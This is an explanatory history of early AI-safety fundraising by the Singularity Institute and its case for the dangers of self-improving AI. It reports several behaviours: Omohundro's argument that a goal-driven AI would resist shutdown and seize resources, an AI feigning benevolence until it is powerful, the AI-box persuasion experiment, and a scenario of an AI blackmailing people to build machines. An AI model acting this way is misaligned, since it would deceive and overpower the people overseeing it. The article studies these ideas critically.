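# Existential risk from superintelligence as a case for funding AI safety, 2009–2010

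## Who was raising money to make AI safe in 2009 and 2010?

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human could cause human extinction or a loss almost as permanent. US senators and the heads of AI companies now discuss this risk publicly, but in 2009 and 2010 only a few small organisations worked on it, funded mostly by private donations. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity in the San Francisco Bay Area, appealed most directly to the public for donations. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

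### The basic ideas

GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), a set of interview notes by a charity evaluator, defines existential risks as catastrophes that either wipe out humanity or drastically and permanently damage what its descendants could become. Because the damage must be permanent, a nuclear war that killed most people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute in 2009 and 2010, thought that humanity could probably recover from most catastrophes. He rated AI as the larger existential risk partly because a nuclear winter becomes less deadly over time, while a hostile or indifferent AI would become more capable.

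The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) point out in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, that he deliberately left open how anyone would make such a mind.

One proposed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the gain to improve it further. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first machine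 to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Later writers often called the same event "the Singularity", which gave the institute its name. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term in a 1993 essay that raised the possibility of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for a much more optimistic prediction, which he dated to 2045. People who first encountered the institute in 2010 often assumed it was part of Kurzweil's circle.

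"Friendly AI" was the institute's own term. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) used it to mean an AI whose motives are benevolent and stay that way as the AI rewrites itself. They argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI that starts with good goals, and can foresee what a change to its own code would do, should reject bad changes for the same reason. So they saw the task as getting the goals right at the start, and did not think an extra "conscience module" could restrain an AI that wanted something else. They also thought an AI with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the energy and materials that people live on.

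### The Singularity Institute and its change of aim

The institute did not begin as a safety organisation. On 1 January 2000 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, published *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document proposing an institution to bring the Singularity about. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology compiled from public records, dates the institute's founding by Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, to 27 July 2000. In a note later added to the plan, Yudkowsky explained that a private research team would now design a "seed AI", meaning an AI built to understand and improve itself.

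By April 2001 the Singularity Institute had charitable status and could offer American donors a tax deduction. Yudkowsky (2001) announced this to a mailing list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* In a longer announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that donors would be supporting the institute's aim to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the first AI to exceed human ability.

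According to a January 2024 strategy update by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, the founders at first wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible because they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence brings greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky had thought that if there were moral truths, a superintelligence would find them. On that assumption, a superintelligence would be more or less safe by default, and delay would be the main danger. Yudkowsky later came to believe that the assumption was wrong, because a mind can be extremely good at reaching goals that are worthless or lethal from a human point of view.

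Yudkowsky describes how his view changed in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). By 2001 he had written at length about how to make an AI's goals benevolent, but he still planned to build one. He recalled that he always wore a seat belt, but had grown up believing that the future itself was indestructible, and did not "emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". In late 2002 he asked what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if they had worked. He concluded that they would have killed everyone, and that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build an AI safely.

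According to Yudkowsky, both the public and other researchers wanted to see programmers writing code, and a person who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost standing. The first reader to comment on the essay wrote "show us the code", then added that it was a joke. From then on, the institute was a charity in the awkward position of asking people to pay for thinking about a machine that nobody knew how to build and that the institute did not want anyone to build yet.

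Sources differ on when the change happened. MIRI's own history page spreads it over 2000 to 2003, Bourgon puts it around 2003, and Burden and colleagues write that the timing is unclear. The institute's public description changed later than its founder's views. In April 2004 a blogger copied it out in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), and it still called the institute a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The institute still wanted to build superintelligence after the change, so the wording was not entirely out of date. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because the benefits and competitive advantages were too large, and that promoting Friendly AI was the better course. Donors in those years were paying for a safer way to build superintelligence, whereas MIRI today wants all AI development to stop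 until somebody has solved the safety problem.

### The people

By 2009 Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known thinker, but he did not run it. Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 until he left early in 2009, had launched the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other future technologies, and moved the office from Atlanta to California. Michael Vassar, who was president until 2012, announced his role in a blog post on 16 February 2009. Michael Anissimov, who had joined as advocacy director in 2004, became media director at about the same time.

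Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman did much of the thinking about risk and about what a donation might achieve. Both co-wrote the 2010 paper with Yudkowsky, which listed Shulman as a visiting fellow. In 2005, Shulman had played the human gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, a role-play in which Yudkowsky, as an imprisoned AI, used only text to try to persuade the gatekeeper to release him. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky succeeded.

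Ben Goertzel fitted in less easily, because the institute feared carelessly built AI and he was trying to build a general AI himself. He became the institute's director of research in September 2007, and the following summer he started OpenCog, an open-source project to build one, with the institute's support. He held the post until 2010. That October, Goertzel (2010) complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the topic and still hadn't found a clear logical argument for the institute's central fear. He did accept that advanced AI might be an existential risk, which made him a more awkward critic for the institute than someone who thought the whole subject silly.

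### Who else was asking, and how little anyone spent

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University was the academic counterpart. Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI. Its money came from James Martin, a technology writer and entrepreneur who that year gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it went to Bostrom's group, as Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts. Bostrom remembered the result as "a little space" where a person could work on such questions full-time. The Oxford Martin School supported the institute directly until 2012, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom's researchers therefore had steady funding throughout 2009 and 2010, while the Singularity Institute had to go back to its donors every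 year.

Martin also used a matching challenge, in which a sponsor promises to match other people's gifts up to a limit. The Singularity Institute relied on the same method. In March 2009 Martin offered to match up to $50 million in gifts to the whole school. The Oxford Martin School reported that thirty donors took up the offer and that the drive raised $100 million in all, during a financial crisis. The money was for research on many global problems, and only some of it can have reached Bostrom. The Singularity Institute's largest challenge of the period had a limit of $125,000, one four-hundredth of Martin's.

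The Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada nonprofit, sought donations for defences against a long list of catastrophes, including asteroids, engineered viruses and AI. It was marginal even in this small field. In 2013, Shulman gave GiveWell a list of the groups that explicitly worked on existential risk, and Lifeboat was not among the five he named. Two of those five, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a centre at Cambridge University, had not yet started in 2010.

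Shulman's interview is also the best guide to how much money there was, though it describes the field three years later, after it had grown. The Future of Humanity Institute then had a budget of $1.1 million and the equivalent of twelve full-time staff. The budget also covered Oxford's overheads, conferences and work on subjects other than AI, so universities very likely spent much less than that on AI risk in 2010. The Cambridge centre had one employee, whom it shared with Oxford. Shulman also thought that academic grants often pulled the work toward whatever interested the funder. He knew of no major philanthropist who gave to prevent global catastrophes mainly for the sake of future generations.

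Efforts to reduce other dangers received far more money. The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins had started a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemic prevention in 2006, and governments were spending billions of dollars a year on nuclear security. AI safety had no comparable public programme, and no government opened an institute for it until Britain did in 2023. Of the companies that now lead the field, OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Google DeepMind's forerunner was a London start-up in its first year.

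ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists expenses of $6.51 million for 2024, the latest year in its collection of the charity's tax filings. That is about 52 times the limit of the $125,000 challenge, and MIRI is now one modest organisation among many. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after the faculty it belonged to had frozen its fundraising and hiring for more than three years.

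### From LessWrong to the second matching challenge

Much of the argument over giving took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009. It grew out of essays he had written on a blog run by the economist Robin Hanson. The site brought the Singularity Institute volunteers, visiting researchers and donors, and the institute's 2011 strategic plan listed recruiting supporters through LessWrong as a goal. Sceptics could also answer the appeals there, in front of the people most likely to give.

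Most of these dates come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*:

- February 2009: Yudkowsky launches LessWrong, and Vassar introduces himself as the institute's president.
- During 2009: the institute starts its Visiting Fellows Program, which brings people in for several weeks of joint research.
- 3–4 October 2009: the Singularity Summit meets in New York.
- November 2009: an intern, Amy Willey, discovers that a former contractor has stolen money from the institute. By the end of the year she is its chief compliance officer.
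- December 2009: the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentions Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time.
- Winter of 2009–10: the institute runs the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, the first of the period's two matching drives.
- 14–15 August 2010: the Summit meets in San Francisco.
- 29 October 2010: Goertzel publishes his essay on the "Scary Idea".
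- 21 December 2010: the second drive opens. Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and Edwin Evans promise to match gifts dollar for dollar, up to $125,000.
- 20 January 2011: the Tallinn–Evans challenge closes.

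## How did the argument run from self-improving AI to human extinction?

Anna Salamon opened the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009 with a short version of the Singularity Institute's whole case. Salamon, in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, defended four claims:

1. Intelligence can radically change the world.
2. An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
3. An intelligence explosion that nobody controls would kill everyone and destroy nearly everything people care about.
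4. A controlled one could save humanity, and although control is difficult, it is worth the effort.

The transcript of the talk is rough, but Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a blog post written the same day, records the claims in almost the same words. They differ in certainty, since an explosion *may* be sudden but an uncontrolled one *would* kill us. The transcript has "would" where Salamon lists this third claim and "could" where she defends it. Wood wrote "would", while Salamon and her co-authors used "could" in their 2010 paper.

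The argument is conditional. If people build an AI that can redesign itself, and nobody has taken great care over its goals, they should expect a catastrophe. Salamon did not say when this would happen or how likely it was. She said her claims did not rest on Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) or on any one way of building AI. She compared talking about AI in general to talking about all the animals that aren't starfish. So she looked for features that very different AIs would probably share, much as eyes and energy stores appear on many branches of life.

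Donors who wanted a longer version of the argument could read the 2010 paper or Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

### Claim 1: intelligence can change the world

Salamon compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever. An intelligent being may start with very little physical power, as humans did with stones and wood, but the better it is at finding ways to reach its goals, the more it can do with that power, including gaining more. She added that matter is rarely already in the best arrangement for a given goal, so almost any agent with a goal has a reason to rearrange it, and a smarter agent can find more ways to do so.

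Many people found this hard to take seriously. In his chapter, Yudkowsky argued that the word "intelligence" makes people think of what separates Einstein from a dull student. They can then imagine a clever machine being helpless against an armed man, forgetting that it took intelligence to invent firearms. Yudkowsky thought the useful comparison was between humans and other animals. The village idiot and Einstein sit at almost the same point on a scale that starts with the amoeba, and he saw no reason why AI should reach that point and stop. Salamon quoted Michael Vassar, the institute's president: "Humans are the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent." On this view, evolution raised human intelligence slowly and blindly until people could just about sustain a culture. Culture then moved so much faster than evolution that people have not had time to become much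 smarter.

Salamon's example for the other end of the scale was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal predictor. AIXI considers every pattern that a computer program could produce and keeps those that fit its data. Salamon said that it could work out the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium. She also called it a "theoretical toy", and no real computer could run it. AIXI is good evidence that people draw far fewer conclusions from their data than the data allow, but it does little to show that anyone could build a machine that does much better.

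An AI would also need a way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined one that starts with only an internet connection. It learns to predict protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or tricks somebody to get the vials that arrive mixed. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions and build better machines. He estimated that all this would take about a week.

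Yudkowsky argued that physics allows a brain that thinks a million times as fast as a human one, because neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second and nerve signals travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light. Such a brain would do a year of human thinking every 31 seconds, and 19,500 years of it in a week.

This scenario is the weakest support for the first claim, because it depends on a series of chemical steps that nobody had tried. Yudkowsky warned in the same chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable, and he presented this route only as one he could think of. Salamon described a more modest route, in which an AI that can display text on a screen persuades people to act physically on its behalf.

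If the first claim is false, most of the danger disappears. Yudkowsky granted that a hostile AI only as capable as a very gifted person would not be much more of a threat than a hostile human genius.

### Claim 2: the explosion may be sudden

The feedback loop behind the second claim comes from I. J. Good, though the worry is older. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. Good was already describing an intelligence explosion in 1959. His famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), began with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine *early*, and was not mainly a warning. The institute adopted Good's feedback loop but not his view that the machine should be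 built soon.

An intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow from Good's definition, though he concluded that it "unquestionably" would. By that definition, the machine can design a better machine than people can, but each new design might take longer to find than the last, in which case progress would stay steady or slow down.

Yudkowsky and colleagues dealt with this in 2010 by describing two opposed pressures. A more capable AI is better at AI research, which speeds things up. It also uses up the easy improvements first, which slows things down. A simple equation makes the contest easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the institute did not use it in its case:

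dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the AI's ability at AI research, set to 1 at the start, and t is time in years. The constant c is the initial speed of improvement, and the exponent k measures how much each gain in ability speeds up the next. If doubling the AI's ability doubles the rate of progress, k is 1. If the rate rises by only 41 percent because harder problems offset part of the gain, k is 0.5. If progress becomes 2.8 times as fast, perhaps because a more capable AI also earns money to buy more computers, k is 1.5.

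For k = 1 the solution is I = e^(ct). For any other k it is I = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k)). With c = 0.1, so that ability starts out growing at 10 percent a year, the three cases go like this:

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Ability after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Ability after 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | unbounded |
| Ability after 100 years | 36 | about 22,000 | – |
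| Time for the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Time for the third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |

When k is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, so growth is slower than exponential. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period of 1/((k − 1)c), which is twenty years in the last column. The equation leaves out physical limits such as energy, materials and the speed of light, so in practice a k above 1 means that growth keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit of that sort.

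For people living through an explosion, the starting rate of improvement, c, matters as much as the exponent, k, though most arguments focus on the exponent. If k = 0.5 but the AI works a thousand times faster than the table assumes, its ability rises 36-fold in about five weeks instead of a hundred years. Improvement could therefore happen faster than human institutions could respond, even without a mathematical explosion. If k = 1.5 but ability starts growing at 0.1 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the runaway takes two thousand years, which could be too slow for anyone now living to notice.

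Much of what the institute said about speed concerned copying. Salamon pointed out that the first digital mind would be hard to make, but the second would be a copy of a file. If the first one cost a million dollars a day to run, there could not be many copies. If it ran on an ordinary computer, there could be billions. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought there would probably be a surplus of hardware, because most AI researchers at the time believed that software was the bottleneck. Computers would keep improving until someone wrote the right program, and by then there might be plenty of computers able to run it. Salamon also thought that researchers could edit a digital mind far more easily than a person. Raising a child takes twenty years and often has unexpected results, whereas a programmer could test a change to a digital mind in minutes and copy the versions that did best.

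None of this gives a value for either number. Yudkowsky relied on a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows if each splitting causes, on average, more than one other. Fermi's team slowly and steadily added layers of uranium and graphite until that average reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that come out about ten seconds late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

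Yudkowsky asked his readers to think of self-improvements in place of neutrons. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the chain dies out after about 1,700, but if it leads to 1.0006, the chain can go on without limit. A tiny, gradual change in the cause can therefore have an enormous effect, and we can infer little from slow progress in AI research about how fast a finished AI would improve itself. The comparison is a good answer to people who thought AI's slow history ruled out a jump, but it is not evidence that a threshold exists for AI or that one was near. Fermi had calculated that his pile would reach the threshold between layers 56 and 57, and in 2009 nobody could do a similar calculation for AI.

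Yudkowsky's other main example was human evolution. People have about three times as much brain as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, and under steady selection pressure this modest difference took them from caves to skyscrapers. This is a real case of a sharp jump in what intelligence can do, but it is the only one, and people living in caves already had much the same brains as people today. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still described the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

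If the second claim is wrong and AI improves slowly, it would still be dangerous, but people could notice that a system had the wrong goals while they were still able to change them, and laboratories could learn from one another's mistakes. Yudkowsky accepted that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to a plan in which most AIs are Friendly and keep the rest in check. He still wanted to prepare for the jump because he thought the preparations would also work for slower progress, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. This is reasonable if the same safety research serves both cases. But if slow progress calls for different work, such as laws and inspections, the money spent preparing for a jump would do more good elsewhere.

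### Claim 3: an uncontrolled explosion would kill us

An AI that could kill everyone might have no reason to. Yudkowsky called overlooking this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it would do so only if it wanted cheesecake. He listed "AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it" as another example of the fallacy. The third claim therefore needs an account of motive, and the institute's account had two parts.

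The first part of the argument is that an AI's goals need not be anything like ours. Yudkowsky argued this from biology. If a complex organ or mental ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so it would hardly ever work. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, which is why people everywhere feel joy, anger and fear and show them with the same facial expressions. No such process makes AIs alike. Two AI designs, he wrote, might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia". Salamon used food as an example. People like fruit and dung beetles like dung because their receptors differ, and a designer could set those receptors either way. She thought the same was true of curiosity, play and love.

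The argument held that an AI could be dangerous even if its only goal was something harmless in itself, such as playing chess. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used this example at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his ten-minute summary, Omohundro (2009) said that a powerful chess robot without very careful design would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

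He started by defining an intelligent system simply as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A chess robot that fits this definition has a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps it in every later game. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. Space, time, energy and matter would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, and by default it has no reason to avoid hurting others in the process. Salamon made the same point using the example of a child. Nobody knows whether the child will want to be a chemist or a doctor, but sleep, education and friends will help in either case.

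The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro drew here on the economic theory of rational choice. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and never end up better off. A system that can inspect its own workings would want to remove such contradictions before anyone exploited them. According to a standard theorem, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single scale of preferences, which economists call a utility function. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to write its utility function down explicitly and then to guard it, because a future version with a different goal would work against the present one. He allowed three exceptions:

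- The goal might refer to itself, as when a system values having the number zero stored where its goal should be.
- The goal might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worth the loss.
- The system might gain by visibly adopting a taste for revenge, so that others are afraid to attack it. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with this one.

Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore thought they could be avoided, but only if the designer acted to prevent them. He came to find the logic almost too simple to argue about. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends why a chess robot should avoid being turned off, although adults had stood up at his lectures, red in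 the face, to deny it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a better objection than theirs. It argues that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of options its designers gave it, so extra computing power would never lead it to steal hardware. A chess program, for example, searches through positions on a board, and its off switch is not on the board. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's claim was only about systems powerful enough to model the wider world and themselves within it. An AI without the drives would lack the motive that the third claim depends on. A superintelligence that only answered questions about a board would threaten nobody, whatever its ability. The argument would then apply only to AIs built to pursue goals in the world, which are the ones with the most obvious commercial use.

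The last step of the argument was that an AI with alien goals and Omohundro's drives would treat human bodies, and the air, sunlight and land that people need, as resources. In the best-known line of his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote of the AI that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and they concluded that human survival would then be unlikely.

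Salamon answered three hopeful objections to this argument. The first was that an AI would keep people alive as trading partners. She replied that even an AI that wanted partners could probably make better ones out of the same matter. The second was that it would leave us alone, as we leave ants alone, but people have left less and less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. The third was that an AI would at least carry human culture forward. She thought it more likely to scrap that culture, the way a programmer scraps tangled old code.

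Yudkowsky and colleagues added a reason why testing might not help. A weak AI with bad goals would do best to act benevolent until it was powerful, since people would destroy it if it revealed them. A wide range of designs might therefore look safe at first. This makes the argument more alarming and also harder to check, because an early AI could behave well whether its design was safe or dangerous.

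The weakest step in the third claim is Salamon's move from "most goals" to the goals an AI would actually have. Counting possible minds doesn't give the probability of disaster, because engineers try to build a mind that does what they want rather than picking one at random. If that is easy, it hardly matters how many possible minds would be dreadful.

### Claim 4: a controlled explosion could save us

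The institute used "control" to mean choosing the right kind of AI before an intelligence explosion began, not guarding an AI once it was running. Salamon said that trying to steer an explosion under way would be like trying to control an atomic bomb in the middle of the blast. She thought people could choose the right kind beforehand for the same reason they can build bridges. An engineer cannot predict how every possible heap of steel will behave, but only has to find one design that will reliably stand up.

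Yudkowsky's chapter describes how one proposal might fail. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested giving intelligent machines an inborn love of humans. They would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then be rewarded by human happiness. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program trained on smiling faces might respond just as well to a tiny picture of a smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by helping people, and everything would look fine. Once it was powerful, it might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky supported his point with a story about an army program that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy days instead, though he admitted that the story may not be true. Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning (training by reward) does not generally go wrong in the way Yudkowsky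 described.

To support the fourth claim, Yudkowsky also had to explain why a small charity could make any difference. He sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. He dismissed plans that fail if a single person refuses to cooperate. He thought plans that need a majority, such as new laws, could work but would take decades and a good deal of luck. A local plan needs only enough talent and money in one place, and he thought it "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to change world politics.

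A local plan is enough only if the first AI to pass some threshold determines the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky assumed that this AI could wipe out humanity if it was unfriendly, and could stop any later AI from doing so if it was Friendly. His precedent was humans, who got only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. If a Friendly AI could not stop later ones, the institute could succeed completely and people could still die, because another laboratory would eventually build an unsafe AI. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

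The case for funding Friendly AI could fail in two ways. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, the only defence is not to build one, which Yudkowsky called "excellent advice" anyway, and donors should pay for prevention instead. If safety is easy, any competent company would manage it without charity. A fundraiser for Friendly AI therefore had to believe that the problem was too hard for ordinary engineers to solve alongside their other work, but not too hard for a few well-funded people to solve in time.

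Yudkowsky also argued that superintelligence could save humanity from extinction. He thought humanity couldn't survive for long unless it cut every extinction risk nearly to zero, since even a risk of one in a thousand each year would leave only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. He doubted that human institutions would ever be that careful, but hoped that a Friendly AI would be. People who agreed with him therefore had a reason to want superintelligence built as well as a reason to fear it.

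### What the argument left open

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they did "not forecast any particular time" for such an AI to arrive. They said nobody could be confident that it would come in the next few decades, because nobody knew how to build one. But they thought it equally wrong to rule that out, given better algorithms, faster computers, enormous datasets, more corporate research money and new findings in neuroscience.

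They gave no probability for the catastrophe either. Yudkowsky came closest in 2008, when he called sharp jumps in intelligence likely while admitting that he had no precise theory to calculate from. Readers had to supply their own figures, so two people who both accepted the argument as valid could reach very different estimates. Suppose that somebody builds a self-improving AI and takes no special care. A reader who gives each of the first three claims a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, will put the chance of disaster at 73 percent, while one who gives each claim 50 percent will put it at 12.5 percent. Neither figure includes the chance that anyone builds such an AI or that a donation would change the result.

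There is a table of past cases for asteroid strikes but not for AI, and Yudkowsky also thought this lack of figures made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". But without such figures, no one can confidently claim that the risk is either tiny or large.

His argument about timing was stronger. He argued that people should start early, even without a date, because the mathematics of Friendly AI would take years to work out and had to be finished before the first powerful AI was built, and past inventions had seldom come with clear warning. But this reasoning doesn't show how early is too early. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. A donor who believed him could have funded safety research on the same grounds 45 years before the institute's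 appeals, when hardly anyone could have said what to study.

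## Which steps of the argument were disputed, and how do they stand now?

The longest dispute was over the second claim, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued about it with the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog. They exchanged opening posts in June and argued at length from November, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was slang for an AI that improves itself from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight.

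Hanson accepted more of the argument than most critics did. In *When Is "Soon"?* he recalled that he and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to come and to matter a great deal. But he objected to the scenario in which a single harmless-looking machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

### Could one machine overtake everyone else?

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company planned to keep the improvements to itself until it could suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

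The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hardly anyone has seen so far ahead in a technology so well suited to improving itself. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this by saying that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be different.

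Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor leave the rest behind, such as when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Competitors stay closer together when they buy from one another, share standards and learn one another's secrets. He thought such leaks had become more common over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, but farming and industry did not leave a single winner.

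Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not.

Yudkowsky's case rested on a distinction between whatever does the improving and the things it improves. Evolution produced cats, but cats do not change how evolution works. Scientists produce better theories and instruments, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases the improver stays nearly fixed while its products accumulate. The rare changes to the improver itself, such as sex in biology and writing in human culture, each began an era of faster improvement. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no fixed part, so he thought past growth curves were a poor guide to it.

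Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, and he checked it against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but he thought the three had raised growth rates by similar amounts. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

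Later in the debate Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, because progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A reader asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted he could not calculate the speed. Yudkowsky answered that he could know the range of speeds people could follow was narrow without knowing what the speed would be. But human speed is not an arbitrary target because, as another comment pointed out, people do all the early work of improving an AI and then supply its parts, so its progress starts at roughly their pace.

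Hanson also expected rapid change. Judging by earlier accelerations, he thought the next great change might make the world economy double about once a month. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, written two years later, he still thought that growth would likely speed up "greatly and suddenly", and that uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures with values unlike ours. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could bring about such a change alone. If none could, the institute's plan to make the first AI Friendly would lose most of its point.

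### Self-improvement in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more organisational investment.

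In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI would then account for much of the progress, but progress would not accelerate. In the previous section's equation, the gains from a better researcher would roughly cancel out the losses from harder problems. The October report is better evidence about speed because it measured the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was naming a cause. The report does not rule out an acceleration later, when fewer code changes need a person.

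There is no sign yet of Hanson's monthly doublings. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI, according to Axios (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). At that rate, it would take more than sixteen years to double.

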